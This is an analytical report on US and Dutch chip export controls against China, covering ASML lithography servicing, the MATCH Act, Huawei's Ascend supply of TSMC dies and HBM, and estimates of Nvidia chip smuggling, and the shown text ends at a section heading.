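Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. China has no EUV machines from ASML, so the report is not evidence that ASML could do the same to the DUV machines in Chinese fabs. ASML's leverage over those machines is its ability to withhold parts, updates and engineers, which would take longer to have an effect.

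The US government used a similar hold on foreign-owned plants in 2025, when it withdrew permissions that had let Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC bring American equipment and parts into their Chinese fabs without a license for each shipment. The withdrawal took effect at the end of December. The Commerce Department said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansion or better technology, and it then approved supplies for 2026 through annual licenses. Annual licensing gives the government continuing control over a plant even if its owner bought the machines long ago, and no comparable control exists for a rack of H100s.

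An engineer who services a lithography machine can see where it is and perhaps what it prints, but not what the finished chips will compute. Withdrawing service cuts off the supply of future chips but doesn't affect those already made.

### The fight over servicing in late 2026

American citizens and residents cannot legally service restricted equipment in China, but ASML's other employees can if they follow Dutch rules. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in April 2026, would close that gap. As of early December, it had not become law.

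The bill would bar immersion DUV sales to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, sets out how the Senate version would work:

1. The United States first tries to persuade its allies to adopt comparable restrictions. It has 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 more.
2. If diplomacy fails and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must impose the restrictions on foreign manufacturers itself.
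3. Repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese plants then need a US license, which officials would deny as a matter of policy.

The servicing clause is the more drastic part because, as Tom's Hardware observes, it would target the installed ASML machines used to make every advanced chip that China currently produces. The United States has some means of enforcing the clause, since ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013.

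The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defense authorization act. The chairmen of three House committees called for this on 12 November, and a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said on 25 November that she expected it to happen. That day, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress to argue that the bill could damage the technological lead it is supposed to protect, The Hague Insider reported on 3 December in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

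IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The dispute matters because control through the chokepoints assumes that the governments with authority over them can act together. They have done so on EUV since 2019, but the Netherlands openly opposes the United States on servicing. A ban imposed over Dutch objections would be harder to enforce than one that Dutch officials wanted.

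### Prototypes and production

Dutch and American control over Chinese chipmaking lasts only as long as China cannot build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret, state-run project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, partly with components salvaged from older ones. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, which the team could not make as well as Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

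The newest claim is for an EUV light source, a single component of a lithography machine, which the startup Langdao Silex exhibited in the autumn of 2026 without turning it on. The company says that the source produces over 15 watts and that 90% of its parts are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the sources of about 10 watts in ASML's demonstration machines of 2007. The comparison probably favors Langdao, which seems to measure the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures what is left after the light has been collected. Early versions of ASML's later production series had 125 to 150 watts, still too little for volume manufacturing. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho says that China announced a DUV machine several years ago and that he has yet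 to hear of its use in mass production.

ASML's own history is the best evidence of how far a prototype is from a product. It had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came in 2019. The AI Futures Project turns this history into a forecast. It judges that the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2020, so at ASML's pace China would reach the same point between:

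2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 and 2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039

A second method assumes that China would take as long as the whole industry did to develop EUV commercially. That took 23 years, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to 2020. Counting from China's 2015 industrial plan gives 2038, or 2044 if the count starts with its more serious push around 2021.

The forecasters acknowledge that ASML's history is weak evidence for how fast China will progress. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML spent time on xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. Chinese engineers also have state money and increasingly capable AI systems. But China could also be slower, because ASML relied on 5,100 suppliers, some of them already the best in the world, while Chinese firms supply less than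 1% of the light-sensitive coatings China uses even for the main types of DUV lithography.

The chokepoint is eroding first in DUV. According to TrendForce, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Production is small so far, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, compares this with the 131 that ASML shipped in the previous year.

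The published dates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events:

| Event | Whose estimate | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen prototype makes working chips | Chinese government target | 2028 | Reuters |
| Shenzhen prototype makes working chips | People close to the project | 2030 | Reuters |
| All-Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | by 2030 | AI Futures Project |
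| Volume production of immersion DUV machines | UBS, a bank | 2028 to 2031 | TrendForce |
| Immersion DUV machines in large-scale use for 7-nanometer chips | AI Futures Project | 2032 to 2038 | AI Futures Project |
| Chinese EUV machines | UBS | unlikely before 2036 | TrendForce |
| EUV machines in large-scale use for 5-nanometer chips | AI Futures Project | 2037 to 2044 | AI Futures Project |

The dates for the Shenzhen prototype are compatible with those for commercial EUV, because China could print a working chip in 2030 and still need most of the following decade to print millions at a reasonable cost. Only the later date matters much for the supply of AI chips. The July report on DUV fits less well with the slower forecasts, but the machines it describes are meant for 28-nanometer chips. Using them to make 7-nanometer chips requires multipatterning, which needs much tighter alignment,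 and ASML took about eight years to get from machines of that class to one that could do it.

### Do the controls speed up the substitutes?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines, according to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a financial interest in making this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

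Better support for the argument is that Chinese chipmakers long refused to use domestic lithography machines, because any firm that could get an ASML machine had higher yields and output with it. SMEE, the oldest Chinese maker, has sold hardly any of its 90-nanometer machines. Toolmakers improve their products by working with fabs that run real wafers, so a ban gives Chinese toolmakers the customers they most lacked. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion machine in 2025, after export controls had cut it off from new ASML ones.

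But China was trying to replace foreign lithography well before the controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese firms will replace foreign equipment whatever Western governments do, and that continued sales help them do it. Chinese fabs install domestic tools next to foreign ones and run the same experiments on both, using the foreign tool's data to calibrate the domestic one. The Shenzhen prototype contains parts from machines that ASML sold.

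Chinese toolmakers therefore gain something from both sales and bans, but the balance differs between EUV and DUV. The EUV ban has kept Chinese fabs from using even one machine since 2019, and it's hard to believe that Chinese chipmakers would be further behind today if they had been able to buy them. Dassen's argument is stronger for DUV. Chinese DUV machines are close enough to being useful that a servicing ban could push fabs to adopt them, though the fabs would struggle for some years. Such a ban would do the most damage while nearly all advanced Chinese lines still run on ASML's machines, because the Chinese machines that replace them won't need parts or engineers from the Netherlands.

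## Huawei's AI chips built with TSMC dies and foreign memory

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In 2024, SMIC was still struggling to make enough dies for them on its DUV machines, and no Chinese company made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei got both dies and HBM from abroad, although US export rules barred it from buying either.

### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

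In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names companies that need a US license to receive controlled goods. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC kept making the die for the first Ascend 910 until September 2020, when tighter sanctions ended its business with Huawei.

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency mining hardware supplier Bitmain, could still place orders at TSMC. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made a die for Sophgo that closely resembled the one it had made for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC die. TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that month and stopped supplying Sophgo. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were 7 nanometers or finer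 and could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denies any link to Huawei.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that more than 2.9 million dies reached Huawei. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that favors stricter controls. Reuters also reported nearly 3 million, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gives a lower estimate. Even two million would make this one of the largest known failures of the chip controls, and it was discovered only because a private laboratory opened a finished product.

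Two unnamed people told Reuters in April 2025 that a settlement over the Huawei-linked dies could cost TSMC $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, so the maximum fine would be about $1 billion.

Other companies have paid very different amounts for each dollar of illegal sales:

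- Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion of hard disk drives to Huawei, or about 27% of their value.
- Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for about $72 million of sensors and software, or 50%, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).
- Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million for about $126 million of chipmaking equipment that went to SMIC, or 200%, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

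Applying these ratios to $500 million of wafers gives a fine of about $140 million to $1 billion. Bosch had reported its own violations, which usually lowers a fine, and TSMC might get similar credit for notifying the authorities. The Commerce Department normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, and the company has 30 days to respond. No charge or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

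### How a foundry has to check its customers

In its annual report, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), TSMC says that its role as a foundry "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products. This is fair about what happens after delivery, but it is a weaker defense in the Sophgo case, because a foundry has the complete design of every die it prints and TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 itself.

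The US response was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule of January 2025 reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on an advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted data-center processor. The foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

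1. The company that designed the chip has "approved" or "authorized" status. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and authorized ones go through a know-your-customer check that the foundry documents on a form.
2. The foundry attests that the finished chip lacks the characteristics of a restricted one, such as a very high number of transistors.
3. An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

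Foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports. The first test depends on who the customer is. The other two depend on the chip's physical properties, so they are harder to cheat with a false name, but they only work if the company making the statement knows what the finished chip will contain. Huawei's 910C joins two dies in one package, so a foundry that ships loose dies can't certify what the finished chip will contain.

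A gap opened in the rule within months, when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption only puts a chip in a category, and it was the AI Diffusion Rule that required a license to export that category anywhere in the world. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that this left foundries free to supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries, which is close to the situation that Huawei had exploited.

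It is unclear how much harm the gap did. Warren cited press reports that an unknown number of chips might be reaching China. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, shared her concern about the rule but wrote in August that much of the industry already seemed to treat the license requirement as still in force. Patel and colleagues believe that even after the Sophgo affair, Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its data-center CPUs and the switches that link its Ascends, though no official finding confirms this.

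BIS closed the gap on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricts remote access to chips abroad. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule makes two changes for foundries and packaging companies. First, a foundry now needs a license to export a restricted advanced chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew. Second, the two attestation tests are no longer available for designers that are located in certain countries or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. These countries include China and others in several US groups of countries of concern, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such designers generally need approved or authorized status.

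Sophgo could not repeat its order under these terms, because it is a Chinese company and a statement about the chip would no longer be enough. A front company would now have to hide its ownership and register in a country outside the listed groups. It could then use the attestation tests, but an AI processor as large as an Ascend should fail them if the foundry counts its transistors honestly. The remaining weakness is that a customer could get approved or authorized status under false pretenses, and nobody would then have to examine its chips for this purpose.

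### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says that the HBM control took effect on 2 December 2024, but that companies had until 31 December to comply for certain items. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip companies and welcomed other customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million stacks.

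The buying had started before December because the ban was expected. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the US government signaled it nine months in advance.

Some HBM still arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a route through two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, that supplied China with chips that did not work but had HBM attached. On paper these were exports of processors, but the buyer wanted the memory. Patel and colleagues think the route closed after they exposed it in 2025, because the companies' revenues returned to normal, but they don't rule out other routes.

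Epoch AI tried to estimate the smuggling from the same companies' monthly revenue. It treated all revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. This method suggests that enough HBM was smuggled to Huawei in 2025 for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and an unusually good month for legal sales would inflate it.

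### Which part ran out first

An Ascend 910C needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei has D usable dies and M usable stacks, the most 910Cs it can build is:

output ≤ min(D / 2, M / 8)

With the SemiAnalysis figures of 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks, this is:

min(2.9 million / 2, 13 million / 8) = min(1.45 million, 1.63 million) = 1.45 million

On these numbers the dies run out slightly before the memory. But the result assumes that every part reached Huawei and that every finished package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, with the rest going to other Chinese chip designers, and that 80% of packages worked. A failed package wastes its dies as well as its memory, so the packaging losses lower both limits equally. The loss of stacks to other companies lowers only the memory limit, and it is enough to reverse the order:

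| Assumptions | Limit from dies | Limit from memory | Scarcer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei gets every part and every package works | 1.45 million | 1.63 million | Dies |
| 80% of packages work | 1.16 million | 1.30 million | Dies |
| 80% of packages work, Huawei gets 80% of the stacks | 1.16 million | 1.04 million | Memory |
| As in the row above, but with only 2 million dies | 0.80 million | 1.04 million | Dies |

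Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and foreign memory were therefore nearly balanced, and neither was clearly scarcer as long as Huawei relied on imports alone. Which became scarcer depended on whether Chinese factories could replace the dies or the memory.

Huawei also built the older 910B, which uses one die and four stacks of memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is similar, at 800,000. The finished chips from both years contain about 2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. The dies from TSMC alone could have covered all of that.

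The same bookkeeping works for memory. Epoch AI subtracts the HBM that Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 from what it had stored. In stacks of 16 gigabytes, the calculation is:

- Huawei's share of the stockpile: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks
- Left at the start of 2026: 2.8 million stacks
- Enough for: 2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000 910Cs

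The number rises to 430,000 with the memory smuggled in 2025, which let Huawei save some of its own stock. That is well short of the 2026 target of about 600,000 910Cs that Bloomberg reported, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* from the news aggregator Particle.news. Huawei would have needed 6 million memory stacks to reach that target, more than twice what it had left.

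Both starting figures are less certain than the calculation makes them look. The memory figure comes from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI uses it without giving an independent count. If the stockpile was actually 10 million stacks, only 400,000 would have been left at the start of 2026, rather than 2.8 million.

### Memory as the limit in 2026

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They argued that SMIC would have ample capacity for the dies, but that without foreign HBM, Huawei would have to rely on CXMT. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

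The prediction about total output seems to have been wrong. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei itself expected to ship that number. But Epoch AI's breakdown shows how Huawei got there:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM |
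| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which avoid the bottleneck by doing without HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, in which a model reads the user's input. This stage takes a lot of computing but moves relatively little data. Generating the answer moves more, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 750,000 chips with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. Only 240,000 of them use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted.

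The number of chips also overstates the growth in computing power. The 950 delivers about half as many operations per second as an H100, while the 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 in Epoch AI's totals. The 1.5 million Ascends come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year.

Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design, and *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists a card built on the 950PR with 112 gigabytes of HBM from a maker that Huawei does not name. Epoch AI infers that the memory is closer to the kind used in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor for HBM. If Huawei's description is right, some Chinese factory can already make a slow form of HBM in the hundreds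 of thousands, and the chokepoint is weaker than it appears.

Prices in China support the view that memory is the scarce part. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) attributes the rise to the cost of HBM. But HBM is short worldwide, and SK hynix can't meet demand either, so the increase can't be attributed to the US control alone. Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks are stronger evidence. Patel and colleagues report that its negotiators asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or for lithography tools.

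The 950PR does not compete for scarce HBM, so SMIC is more likely to limit its output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that output of the 950PR would fall short of demand, and that SMIC was getting far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. Huawei seems to have dealt with the low yield by making the dies smaller, although this makes the chip weaker. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the illustrative rate of 0.3 fatal defects per square centimeter, about 14% of the larger dies would work and 30% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about four times as many good ones per wafer.

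### How far CXMT has come

CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in large volumes, but it has fallen behind its own schedule for HBM. It planned to launch HBM3, which Nvidia used in the H100, in the first half of 2026. In April it was still not mass-producing it, according to *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* on the Polish site Telepolis.

By late November CXMT had sent samples of the next version, HBM3E, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and says the samples performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed production there.

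Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks optimistic. Each chip needs four stacks, so CXMT and XMC would have had to supply about a million working stacks, which seems unlikely for companies still making samples and doing trial runs. If these chips are delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be closer to 1.3 million.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. From this, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get domestically in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. The chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM would still provide only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2028, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. By then, the older lithography machines in Chinese factories would hold Huawei back about as much as the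 memory shortage.

CXMT can expand partly because it also stockpiled, buying years' worth of equipment in 2024. It expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Japanese suppliers could also still sell it the tools for connecting stacked memory dies. US allies often impose export controls six months after the United States does, or never, and Chinese companies place rush orders in the meantime.

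### The delay that the stockpiles bought

Huawei could not replace the foreign memory, which supports the case for upstream control. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have built more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. This assumes SMIC could have made over 10 million good dies of the larger size, which is doubtful given its yields. But even half as many 910Cs would have had more than twice the computing power of all the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei also redesigned its main product around slower memory, raised its prices and kept using a memory type from several years ago, which it would not have done if the control had no effect.

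The HBM control took legal effect in December 2024, but its practical effect was delayed by one to two years, a long time in a market that more than doubles every year. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it will last into 2026.

Much of the delay came from the one-month gap between the control's announcement and its deadline. Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks in that month, enough for 875,000 910Cs, or 560,000 after Epoch AI's deductions for packaging losses and other buyers. Huawei made about 650,000 910Cs in all of 2025. A control that took effect on the day it was announced would have limited Huawei's production in 2025 instead of 2026, without requiring new technology or another ally.

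The two stockpiles could support a total of 0.8 to 1.45 million 910Cs, equivalent to roughly 0.6 to 1.1 million H100s. This is 3% to 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and TSMC and Samsung can no longer control those chips.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026. In those 20 months SMIC expanded enough to take over most of the work, so the cutoff never left Huawei without dies. Huawei's memory stock lasted about as long, but CXMT was not ready when that ran out. A chokepoint's effect on a buyer with a stockpile therefore depends on whether the stockpile lasts until a domestic supplier can replace the missing part.

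## Nvidia servers diverted to China and the proposal to make chips report their location

Chinese companies can get Nvidia chips through intermediaries. A company outside China orders servers, and someone then ships them to China without the required US license. Smugglers need to hide the trade only outside China, because China doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls. The incentive to smuggle grew when the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, and again in April 2025, when it began requiring a license even for Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025.

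### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors brought charges over Nvidia servers allegedly diverted to China. One defendant was a co-founder of Supermicro, the American company that built the servers, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Prosecutors say the defendants steered servers worth $2.5 billion to a buyer identified in the indictment as Company-1. They say this buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many machines, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China.

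The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that allegedly went to Company-1. Prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May of 2025. Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the total did. It estimates that all the servers held about 80,000 processors, half of them B200s, with a combined computing power equal to that of 141,000 H100s.

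The indictment does not prove any of this, and the cases in which someone has admitted guilt are much smaller. In one, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of diverting Nvidia servers to China largely because it imported more processors than Nvidia found at its sites. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, including at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000.

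The 50,000 processors in the gap could have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse, on the way to a new site or with another buyer in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that they have computing power equal to about 111,000 H100s, and its model includes the possibility that none reached China.

A US export-control official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024, after the size of the company's purchases raised suspicion. The Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* recounts a *New York Times* report that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes. This worried American officials because Megaspeed could ship boxed servers elsewhere as soon as the inspector left. They suspected that some chips were already in China but had no conclusive proof.

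The Commerce and Justice departments published their own account on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean authorities. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement cites 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations but announces no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

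A Malaysian subsidiary may have kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

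Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, 17 months after its agents visited. The details come from two minor outlets. Attack of the Fanboy's *Will Howard Lutnick testify before the Senate Banking Committee* cites federal records for the listing. Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026) dates it to 23 November and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blaming Commerce for the delay. The listing restricts new shipments to Megaspeed but doesn't recover the 50,000 missing processors or stop the other 86,000 from running.

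In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers were sent from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were trying to establish whether that was their final destination. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate that May, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could help officials detect diverted chips after export.

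On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (The Korea Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony was moved from 10 to 17 December (Hindustan Times, *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*). The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

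### Estimating the smuggling that nobody has detected

Epoch AI collected the publicly alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine tenths of the computing power in them:

| Case | Processors | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | Gap between imports and inventory |
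| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement |
| All listed cases | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | Mostly unproven |

Epoch AI estimates a total from these cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and computes the result. It makes this estimate in two ways, one based on how chips leave the legal supply chain and the other on how traders sell them in China.

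The diversion estimate has a simple core:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with a median of 25%. A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud.

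A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that three quarters of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with half of the missing Megaspeed processors and all the chips in the smaller cases. Taking off another 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total is then:

- at 80% detection: 150,000 / 0.8 ≈ 190,000
- at 25% detection: 150,000 / 0.25 = 600,000
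- at 10% detection: 150,000 / 0.1 = 1.5 million

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, so another indictment would narrow it only if it also showed how much diversion investigators had been missing.

For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers import without going through these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

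Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to diversion, and estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either method's own interval because a very high draw in one simulation rarely coincides with a very high draw in the other. It may be somewhat too narrow, because the averaging treats the two methods' errors as unrelated, while Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both kinds of evidence.

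Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for CNAS, covering 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The brackets contain 90% intervals:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips through 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
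| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk and 47% more computing power, because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer B200s.

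### 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's

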